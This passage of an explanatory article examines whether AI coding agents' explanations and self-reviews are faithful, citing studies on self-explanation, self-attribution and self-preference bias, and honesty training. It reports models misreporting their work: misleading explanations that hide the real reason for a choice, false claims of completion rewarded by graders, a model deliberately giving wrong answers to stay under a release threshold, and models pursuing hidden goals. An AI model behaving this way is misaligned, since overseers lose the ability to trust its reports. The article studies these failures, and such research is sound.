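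2. A decoding tool turns some of the activations from the original run into words.
3. If Bergman appears among those words, the explanation counts as faithful.

The tests covered three sizes of Gemma 2 and one Mistral model. When the final answer was correct, the name given in the explanation appeared among the decoded activations in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

The largest Gemma model named the correct link in 77.8% of its explanations for correct answers, but the researchers could find that link in its activations only 64.9% of the time. The model may sometimes have gone straight from *Persona* to Sweden, perhaps because the two words often occur together, and then described the steps a person would take, as in the example of adding 36 and 59. The decoding tool may also have missed some links. Even when the researchers found Bergman in the activations, that didn't prove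 the model used him to reach its answer.

For a second set of tasks, sorting news articles and legal documents, they subtracted a concept from the model's activations and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. On average, between 53% and 96% of the concepts that models cited for correct answers had a measurable effect, depending on the model and the task. Larger models did not do consistently better.

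This comes closer than a test on outputs alone to measuring faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it. But it requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of most commercial coding agents don't provide, and the researchers must already know which concepts to look for. The reason "for speed" would be hard to check this way. A model that writes a hash table probably represents something about speed whether or not that influenced the design, so finding the concept would be weak evidence that the reason was true. The researchers would have to remove the concept and see whether the model still wrote a hash table.

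### Using the explanation to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. If a model's explanation for ruling out heart disease is that the patient is young, an observer would expect a different answer for an otherwise identical older patient. An explanation that reveals how a model decides should improve such predictions. Researchers usually call this quality simulatability.

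They measured it in four steps.

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a similar real case in the same dataset, differing in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the similar case. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The researchers ask the first model about the similar case and check both guesses.

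The result is a score called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. Then NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations eliminate 30% of the predictor's errors, reducing them from 30 to 21 per 100 guesses. The score would be 0 if the explanations made no difference and negative if they made the predictor worse.

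Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard cases comparable. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine percentage points, but it eliminates nine out of ten mistakes, so NSG would be 0.90.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions, and the researchers averaged the results.

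Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Bigger models don't always give better explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models' explanations were more informative, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models, and more reasoning effort made little difference. Average NSG varied widely by subject and was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse.

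### When an explanation points the wrong way

Even when explanations help on average, some can be very bad. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Among the ten models they list, the rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. It was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

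Researchers gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which four men would die if a car stayed on course and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle still favored staying on course, but the model chose to swerve and kill the men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

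Each answer looks principled on its own. The problem appears only when someone changes a detail that should not matter if the explanation is true. Making such a change is a useful way to test any stated reason.

In the income task, sex, race and age were no more associated with misleading explanations than other features were. Misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, although these are respectable things to consider. These wider results don't support the conclusion that models mainly hide socially embarrassing reasons. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures reflect difficulty in putting the relevant considerations into words.

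However, the tests gave models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. The researchers leave open how their results relate to cases where a model has something to hide, which might include an agent that weakened a test to make it pass.

### Whether a model explains itself better than an outsider

Since the explanations were useful, Mayne and colleagues could test for privileged access. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, then measured NSG again. If the original model had no special information about its own decision, the replacements should have produced the same NSG.

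The last column of the table divides the outsider's gain by the model's own.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with outsider's explanation | Outsider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that self-explanations are more than reconstruction. But the other model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so reconstruction alone can provide most of it.

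The remaining advantage need not come from a model observing its own computation. Most of these models write working text before they answer, and may have used it in their explanations. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had one, though it was the smallest. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models might also learn facts about their own habits during training, much as a person may know that they always order fish without being able to observe how they decide.

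Two other studies have looked for introspection more directly. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, then trained other models to predict those answers from records of them. The models generally predicted their own answers better than the other models did, even when the other models were more capable, but only on simple tasks. Lindsey (2026) inserted the activations for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Models sometimes named the concept correctly, but even the best usually failed.

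Together these results make some self-knowledge plausible, but it seems patchy. They also suggest that the shop's owner could ask a different model why the agent might have used a hash table, and should get an explanation nearly as informative as the agent's own. If that explanation is also "for speed", the agent's answer contains little that an outsider couldn't have supplied. However, the outside models in the experiment had all given the same answer as the model they were explaining, so a model that would have designed the function differently might give a less informative explanation.

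### The objection from randomness

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests can measure faithfulness in language models. One of their arguments is that the same model can give different answers to the same question, with different explanations. A test that compares single runs may therefore rate an explanation as unfaithful when the difference between runs is due to chance.

Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer from each model for each version of a question, including the traffic dilemma. If GPT-5.2 chose at random whenever the numbers were equal, it would save the women in both versions a quarter of the time. Its claim to have followed a principle would still be false, but so would the conclusion that gender determined its choice. Asking each version a few dozen times would show whether the model was choosing at random or by gender.

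Mayne and colleagues estimated how much randomness in two models' answers contributes to their explanations' shortfall from a perfect score. They collected many answers to each question and considered an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer. It would still be wrong whenever the model gave a different one. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the actual explanations. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about 22 of the 64 points in Qwen's shortfall and 9 of the 65 in Gemma's, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

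Rastogi avoided the problem by making the models always choose the most probable next piece of text. When he repeated 1,264 questions unchanged, no answers changed. People don't normally run coding agents this way, so they have to repeat a test to see how much the results vary.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that trivial changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. Repeating the same test doesn't address this problem, so testers also need a dummy edit, like Rastogi's irrelevant sentence, to measure how often the answer changes when nothing relevant has. Tests that include both repeats and dummy edits can overcome these objections, but many simpler ones are hard to interpret.

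### From short answers to programs

The experiments on stated reasons described above tested models' reasons for answers that were a yes or no, a name or a category. None tested a model's reasons for writing a program. Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem, so their 11% to 37% can't be used to estimate how informative a coding agent's reasons are.

Programs are harder to test than yes-or-no answers. A prediction about a yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but two versions of a function may differ in many ways, most of them unimportant. An agent also makes many choices in sequence, so a file it happens to open early can influence everything it writes later, even though the agent gives one tidy reason for the whole design in its final message.

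A team can still test one choice by treating it as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the function uses a hash table. The owner of the shop could give the agent the original request in a series of fresh sessions and change one thing at a time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the owner changes | Runs that use a hash table |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 |
| Removes an unrelated file | 18 of 20 |
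| Says the list will never exceed 20 customers | 17 of 20 |
| Removes the neighbouring file that uses a hash table | 7 of 20 |

With 20 customers, comparing every record with every other takes only 190 comparisons, so speed no longer matters. The agent still uses a hash table, but usually doesn't when the neighbouring file is removed. Removing an unrelated file has no effect, so the change isn't just a reaction to having one file fewer. These results would be strong evidence against the agent's explanation, "for speed", and in favour of it having imitated the neighbouring file.

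Even this would show only what the agent tends to do. The original session might have been one of the seven runs in 20 in which the agent uses a hash table even with no file to copy. The experiment also takes 80 runs, too many for one small function. It could be worthwhile for a company that wants to know whether its agents choose designs on their merits or copy existing code, since copying would also spread old mistakes.

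## How far an author can grade its own work

Agents often review their own work. A coding agent may read through its change before asking anyone to merge it, and a user can always ask, "Are you sure this is right?" The answer is a grade, whether it is a number out of ten or a reassuring sentence. Most doubts about agents' explanations apply to these grades too, but grades are easier to study because researchers can compare them with test results.

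### Why grading resembles explaining

A check on finished work is more informative the more likely it is to fail when the work is wrong. The shop agent's tests all used records in date order, so they could not have exposed a function that simply kept the last record, whatever its date.

An author's misunderstanding also tends to shape how it checks its work. If the agent assumed the customer file was in date order, it would naturally write a function that relied on that order and test it on lists in that order. Something similar happens when a model writes tests for code that already contains a bug. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the corrected version. Only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug, by failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one.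 The models also wrote substantially more tests that did the reverse, treating the bug as correct behaviour.

According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), tests that run more of the faulty code are not necessarily more likely to catch the fault.

This premise describes a tendency, which is stronger for misunderstandings than for slips. If the agent knew to compare dates as numbers but typed the wrong variable name, it might well notice the mistake on a second reading.

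Many explanations include an implicit grade of the work they describe. When the agent says "It keeps the newest record," it is describing the function, but it is also telling the owner that the function is correct, because that is what the owner asked for. Whatever misled the agent while it wrote the function could mislead it again when it tested and described it. The owner therefore has little reason to trust this implicit grade more than an explicit one from the same agent.

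Unlike a grade, an explanation makes claims that other people can test. The owner refuted "it keeps the newest record" by swapping two records, but could not have tested "9 out of 10" that way. An author may also know things that an outsider would have to discover. The agent that left a placeholder value of 64 in the Bun port had marked it as a placeholder, and an agent that skipped a test has that fact in its context. Whether models also have privileged access to their own decisions is a separate question. Asking the agent what it assumed, skipped or left unfinished is therefore more useful than asking whether the work is good.

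### What a pass is worth

The harm from a lenient reviewer is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose an agent gets 70 out of 100 pieces of work right and 30 wrong. A separate reviewer passes 95% of the right work and 20% of the wrong work. When the agent reviews itself, it passes 98% of the right work and 60% of the wrong work.

| | Separate reviewer | Self-reviewer |
|---|---|---|
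| Right work that passes | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Wrong work that passes | 6 | 18 |
| Chance that passed work is right | 66.5 / 72.5 = 92% | 68.6 / 86.6 = 79% |
| Chance that rejected work is wrong | 24 / 27.5 = 87% | 12 / 13.4 = 90% |

Without any review, the owner would have a 70% chance of getting a working function. Approval from the separate reviewer raises that to 92%, but approval from the agent itself raises it to only 79%. The agent is slightly better at recognising correct work, so the gap is entirely due to the wrong work it approves.

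The last row is more favourable to self-review. When the agent rejects its own work in this example, it is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the separate reviewer. An agent's criticism of its own work can therefore be worth acting on even if its approval is weak evidence. Self-review also takes so little effort that there is no reason to forbid it, as long as nobody treats the agent's approval as an independent check.

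The value of a pass also depends on how hard the work is. If the agent gets 95% of easy jobs right, work that passes self-review has a 97% chance of being right, and work that passes separate review has a 99% chance, a difference that hardly matters. On jobs that the agent gets right only 30% of the time, the chances are 41% and 67%. People are more likely to want reassurance about these harder jobs, where work that passes self-review is still more likely to be wrong than right.

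### Rating the same code in a different place

These rates are based on the assumption that a model is more lenient with its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the work the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

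In their test of code correctness, models wrote patches for real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench. The project's own tests determined which patches were right. A model then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, in one of three arrangements:

1. In a new conversation, the patch appeared in the user's message.
2. In the same response, the model wrote the patch and then rated it.
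3. In a later response, the model rated a patch that appeared earlier in the conversation as its own.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated right patches from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1, and random ones score 0.5.

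When a model rated its own code, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.89 in the same response and 0.92 in a later response. The ratings therefore misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of right and wrong patches in a new conversation, compared with 11 in 100 in the same response and 8 in 100 in a later one. When the model rated a patch as its own, it raised its ratings of wrong patches more than its ratings of right ones. If a team merges anything that scores at least 7, for example, this kind of inflation would lead it to merge more faulty patches.

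The arrangement of the messages mattered less when the model reviewing the code had not written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 that the conversation presented as Claude's own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches it didn't write could therefore miss the problem.

Just telling a model who wrote the work had little effect on its ratings. In a related test, the researchers showed models insecure patches in new conversations and said that the model itself had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its author. Average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10. The bias seems to depend on the model's own work appearing earlier in the conversation, so the easy remedy is to have the model grade the work in a new one.

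The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary coding. An AUROC of 0.99 means the model could tell right patches from wrong ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, which few people who review agents' code will have seen. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and wrote each patch in a single step. The researchers didn't test long sessions in which an agent edits, runs tests and edits again.

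### Errors that a model leaves in its own text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models fix an error without being asked to look for one. Some of the errors were extremely simple, such as "The answer is 3" when the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the false statement is already in the model's own answer. In the other, it is in the user's message. Tsui then checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer.

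Tsui calls the difference a self-correction blind spot and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's text / success rate with the error in the user's text)

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that did not produce long working text before answering, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own answer instead of a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28 / 0.80, or 65%. The models were able to correct many of the errors they left in their own answers, because they corrected the same errors in a user's message.

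Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to that of a related model trained to reason at length. Tsui attributes much of the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show an author correcting a mistake.

Tsui also found that changing the speaker itself affects the model's internal activations. In two small models, subtracting the typical difference in activations between "my text" and "the user's text" made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random change of the same size mostly did not. "Wait" seems to work through an almost separate mechanism.

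But the 64.5% comes from errors that the experimenter had inserted, often in problems that the models could solve. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When Tsui presented these errors to the same models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a lower bound on the share they could have caught in their own text. For the rest, a model may have lacked the right answer, as one would expect if its misunderstanding persists wherever the work appears. Moving the shop's function to a new conversation may make the agent less lenient, but it won't give the agent the shop's date format.

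Models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot, so Tsui's average probably doesn't describe the models behind most current coding agents. This result doesn't show that such models grade finished work fairly, because continuing a text and grading a completed one are different tasks. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, but it still rated its own wrong patches too favourably in Khullar and colleagues' experiment.

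### The dispute over self-preference

Suppose the owner asks two models to write the same function and then asks one of them which version is better. A model has self-preference if it favours its own output over another's by more than the quality warrants. This differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same work differently depending on whether it is presented as the model's own.

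Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers beyond what their quality warrants, is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are better. To account for this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three other models to judge the same pairs of answers in *Beyond the Surface*. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time. The other judges put its win rate at 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones. The outside judges were an imperfect standard, though, agreeing with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100.

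Code allows a firmer standard because people can run it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark would pass each test. The researchers then counted how often a judge said a program had passed a test that it had failed. They divided this error rate for the judge's own programs by its error rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference.

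GPT-5 wrongly passed its own faulty programs at 20 times the rate it wrongly passed other models' (95% confidence interval about 17 to 25). It was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts right, so a high average can hide bias on the judge's own failures. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to or below 1 for several other models. The ratio doesn't measure how many faulty programs got through. A judge that wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has the same ratio as one that wrongly passes 2% and 0.1%.

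A strong programmer's remaining mistakes may be subtle enough to fool any judge, which could produce this effect without bias. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. In the three harder groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the ratio fell from 6 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is consistent with no bias there. The difficulty of the mistakes therefore explains some of the effect but not all of it.

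Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical of earlier estimates. A model that couldn't solve a problem is probably a poor judge of solutions to it. If it chooses its own wrong answer over a right one, it may only be guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and asked again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference:

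self-preference = (support for its own wrong answer) − (support for another model's wrong answer)

When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own incorrect program with a correct alternative, it gave its own an average 37.8% chance of being the better one. It gave other models' incorrect programs about 31%, and this difference of 6.5 percentage points is a better measure of its bias toward its own work than the 37.8% alone. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed no sign of self-preference.

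When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. About half of the results remained statistically significant. The correction also changed which models looked most biased. Some self-preference often remained, particularly in larger models.

The two groups' results are compatible. Pombal and colleagues also compared how a judge treated its own failures and those of other models, but they didn't use matched problems, and they included newer models. Their result for GPT-5 is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't mean every model would have a ratio of 20. It is safer to say that earlier research overestimated self-preference in general and that some models have a lot of it on some tasks.

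The cause may be a repeated mistake rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when it wrote a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the program, and conclude that the program works. Either cause would have the same result for the shop's owner.

### Choosing someone or something to check the work

A checker is most useful if it doesn't share the author's mistakes. The table shows what each option requires and what it may still have in common with the author.

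| Checker | Cost | What it may share with the author |
|---|---|---|
| The same session | One more question | The conversation, the assumptions and the model |
| A fresh session | One more session, with the work copied over | The model's habits and gaps in knowledge |
| Another model in the same family | One more session, possibly at a higher price | Much of the training |
| A model from another family | Often another account, and access to the shop's code for another company | Some training data and common mistakes |
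| A person | Time, often hours for a large change | Little, unless the agent's account persuades them |
| An executable test | Working out the expected result, then a little computing time | Any mistake in the expected result |

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the same session with reviews in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. A fresh session that saw only the finished work had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the experiment didn't establish a difference between that and a fresh session.

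Song claimed a clearer advantage for fresh sessions in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified and finding that the advantage came mainly from another run. The remaining comparison is further weakened because the fresh sessions reviewed Korean work in English while the original sessions used Korean. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show how well a fresh session catches the author's own misunderstandings.

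A fresh session is still the better default for review, mainly because of Khullar and colleagues' results and because it takes few tokens, the units of text that models process. Song estimates that a review uses about 5,000 tokens, while a typical production session uses over 50,000. But even in a fresh session, the reviewer found only 27.1% of the planted errors, and fewer than a third of the problems it flagged matched one.

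The evidence is less clear on what to copy into the new session. The shop's function alone doesn't show that the owner wanted the newest record. But in Song's experiment, reviewers that also received the original request had an F1 of only 23.8%, not significantly worse than without it. The experiment used planted errors, which may not test whether the work meets the request. It seems sensible to include the owner's requirements and leave out the agent's claim to have met them. Specific questions probably help too, as they did when FaithDetector checked work reports.

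*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) repeated the exercise with three reviewers from two developers. The F1 of a strong reviewer other than the original model did not differ significantly from that of a fresh session of the original model, and a cheaper reviewer scored no higher. But the strong reviewer and the fresh session found partly different errors. Of all the errors that either found, both found 41.2%. If each had found 50 errors, about 29 would have been the same.

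One review by the original model and one by a strong outside model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by fresh sessions of the original model. However, the combination didn't find significantly more than two reviews by the outside model. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

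Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined large sets of models and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more errors, as did models with common characteristics such as a developer. Two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

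*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Forecasts may exaggerate the correlation, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Reviewing code is also a different task. But these results are a good reason not to treat agreement between three models as three independent opinions.

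A second review helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. In the invented example, suppose two reviewers each pass 95% of right work and 20% of wrong work, and both approve the shop's function. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.2 of the 30 wrong pieces get past both of them, and the chance that approved work is right rises from 92% to 98%. If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 92%.

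Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of judges from five model families on a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. A majority vote reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as the individual judges, but some bias remained. They found less bias on items where the judges agreed more often. Checking where models disagree is therefore a simple way to choose which parts of an agent's work a person should look at.

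A panel of models may still overrate code from any AI system. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that model judges tended to overestimate the correctness of code written by language models and underestimate that of code written by people. This bias matters if the owner asks a model to choose between the agent's function and a programmer's correction.

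A person is the most expensive reviewer and may not be a good one. In the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions. People are better able to notice that the agent has solved the wrong problem, because they may know things that nobody wrote down. The shop's owner knows that some customers register twice in the same year, which neither the agent nor another model would learn from the code.

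In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could generally improve their answers just by criticising them on request. Correction worked well when models had dependable outside feedback, such as the result of running code. In some of the more optimistic studies, the model was given the right answers, which real users don't have, or started from a deliberately weak prompt that left plenty to improve. Models have changed a lot since then, but a failed test is still evidence that doesn't depend on the author's judgement, because the result comes from running the program.

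A good test for the shop takes a minute to write. It gives the function two records for one customer, dated 2025-3 and 2025-11, and passes only if the function returns the November one. The owner should choose the correct result based on what the shop needs, before looking at what the function returns. If the agent gets the expected result by running the faulty function, the test will require the March record, and the function will pass.

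## Training models to give honest accounts of their work

A user can only check an agent's account after the fact, but the company that trains the model can also change what the model learns to write. It does much of this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (which may be a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can learn anything that raises the score, including behaviour nobody meant to reward.

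### When hiding a gap scores higher

Suppose an agent in training writes the shop's function, and the function skips customers who have no date. The tests include no such customers. The grader gives up to 6 points for passing the tests and up to 4 for a final message that makes the job look complete. (The numbers are invented.)

| Final message | Work | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It keeps the newest record but skips customers with no date" | 6 | 2 | 8 |
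| "It keeps the newest record for every customer" | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The code is identical in both rows, so training on the total makes the false message more likely. Spot checks help only if there are enough of them. If the grader catches the false claim with probability q and then gives no points, the false message earns 10 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than the other message's 8 only when q is greater than 0.2.

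Smyth and colleagues suggest that something like this explains the overclaiming they measured. On an easy task, an agent that reports finishing has usually finished. Longer tasks take more effort to finish, but claiming to have finished them takes no more effort. They describe two ways training could go wrong. The grader may be unable to tell real completion from a convincing claim, or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so nothing in training separated finishing a task from claiming to have finished it.

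They tested neither idea. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading accounts of most of their incomplete reviews. The training didn't solve the problem, though the models might have done even worse without it.

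### How much honesty has to pay

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out the incentive for one simple kind of claim in *Honesty Is a Race*. A model reads a Python function and answers either "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails. A program can confirm that the function fails on that input, but no set of tests can prove a function correct. The model therefore receives a reward of b for answering "correct", without any check, and a reward of r for answering "buggy" if the function fails on the input it gave.

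On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. The honest answer pays only if the model finds an input that works, which it does with probability p. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

p × r / b > 1

Before this training, one code model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If both answers carried the same reward of 1, the bluff would receive 1 and the honest answer would average 0.735. The reward for the honest answer would have to be about 1.36 times as large for the two to break even.

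The researchers trained small models in seven settings, including two with code and several with logic puzzles. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. In some of these runs, the model became less honest at first, because training it to answer "correct" for functions that work also made it more likely to give that answer for buggy ones.

Increasing the reward for honesty doesn't always help. At a ratio of 2, the code models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only about half of them, because they had learned to report bugs that weren't there.

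Rewarding honest answers generously only at the start of training can be enough. The model keeps attempting honest answers and gets better at finding inputs that work, which raises p, and the trainer can then reduce the reward. In three runs on the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92 (using p from before training). When the same model was trained at that ratio from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and later recovered to 47% at most.

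A work report can go wrong in many ways because it contains many claims. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding a model only for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding explanatory pop-ups in seven places on a page, but it had added six and only prepared for the seventh. A faithful correction would keep the six and mention the unfinished one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know about the six. Yang and colleagues propose testing any scoring method by comparing an overstated, a faithful and an overly cautious report of the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, and the faithful one should get the highest score for reporting. They have not tested whether training on such scores would work.

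### A second output that earns points only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two scores by adding a second output, called a confession, after the model's normal answer.

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A new instruction asks the model for a report on that answer.
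3. The model lists everything the answer should have done, including requirements that the user only implied. It assesses whether the answer met each one, with evidence, and lists any uncertainties and judgement calls.
4. A separate grader scores the report for honesty alone. It considers whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
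5. The score for the report affects only the report. Nothing the model admits there lowers the score for its answer.

A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps the points it gained by cheating, and it earns more by admitting what it did. Taking points away for the admission would give the model a reason to hide the cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but didn't get the counts right. In its confession, it reported that it had failed this requirement.

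OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It counted a false negative when the model failed to comply with its instructions and then didn't confess. The average false-negative rate was 4.4%. Because this rate combines two events, it isn't the share of violations that the model failed to confess. For example, if a model broke its instructions in 22% of tests, a false-negative rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess one violation in five.

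*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a requirement, where before it had often only expressed doubt. The results got worse on one test, in which the model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, and gave wrong answers to stay under that limit. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason for doing so.

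The main limit is that a model can't confess an error it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognised. If the shop's agent knew it had skipped the customers without dates, a confession could reveal that. If it wrongly believed the file was in date order, it would honestly report that the function keeps the newest record. Confessions also follow a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer honestly about what the form covers without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about.

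Confessions don't stop the model from misbehaving either. In the table above, the false message would still earn 10 points, and the shop's owner would benefit only if somebody asked for the confession and read it.

### Learning to admit errors from quiz questions

Confession training needs a grader for every report. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried a much simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to imitate 770 short examples. In each one, a user asks a school-level factual question, which the model answers correctly in half the examples and wrongly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model answers honestly.

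The researchers tested whether this would carry over to quite different situations. They used four long tasks in which the model had an ordinary job and an additional instruction that it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to book travel for visitors to a conference using only one airline, even though that airline's flights cost far more. After each task, an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and what it was.

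| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden goal (F1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the goal revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

The trained model almost never claimed to have a hidden goal when it had none. The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still carried out the hidden goals as often as before.

Further experiments suggest why training on 770 quiz answers carried over so far. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed none of the details, so it apparently had to learn to make the mistakes itself. On very hard questions that the model always got wrong, training it to call its answers false mostly removed the benefit, while training it to call them true, as it believed they were, restored much of it. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report its beliefs,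 and it has the same limit as confessions when those beliefs are mistaken.

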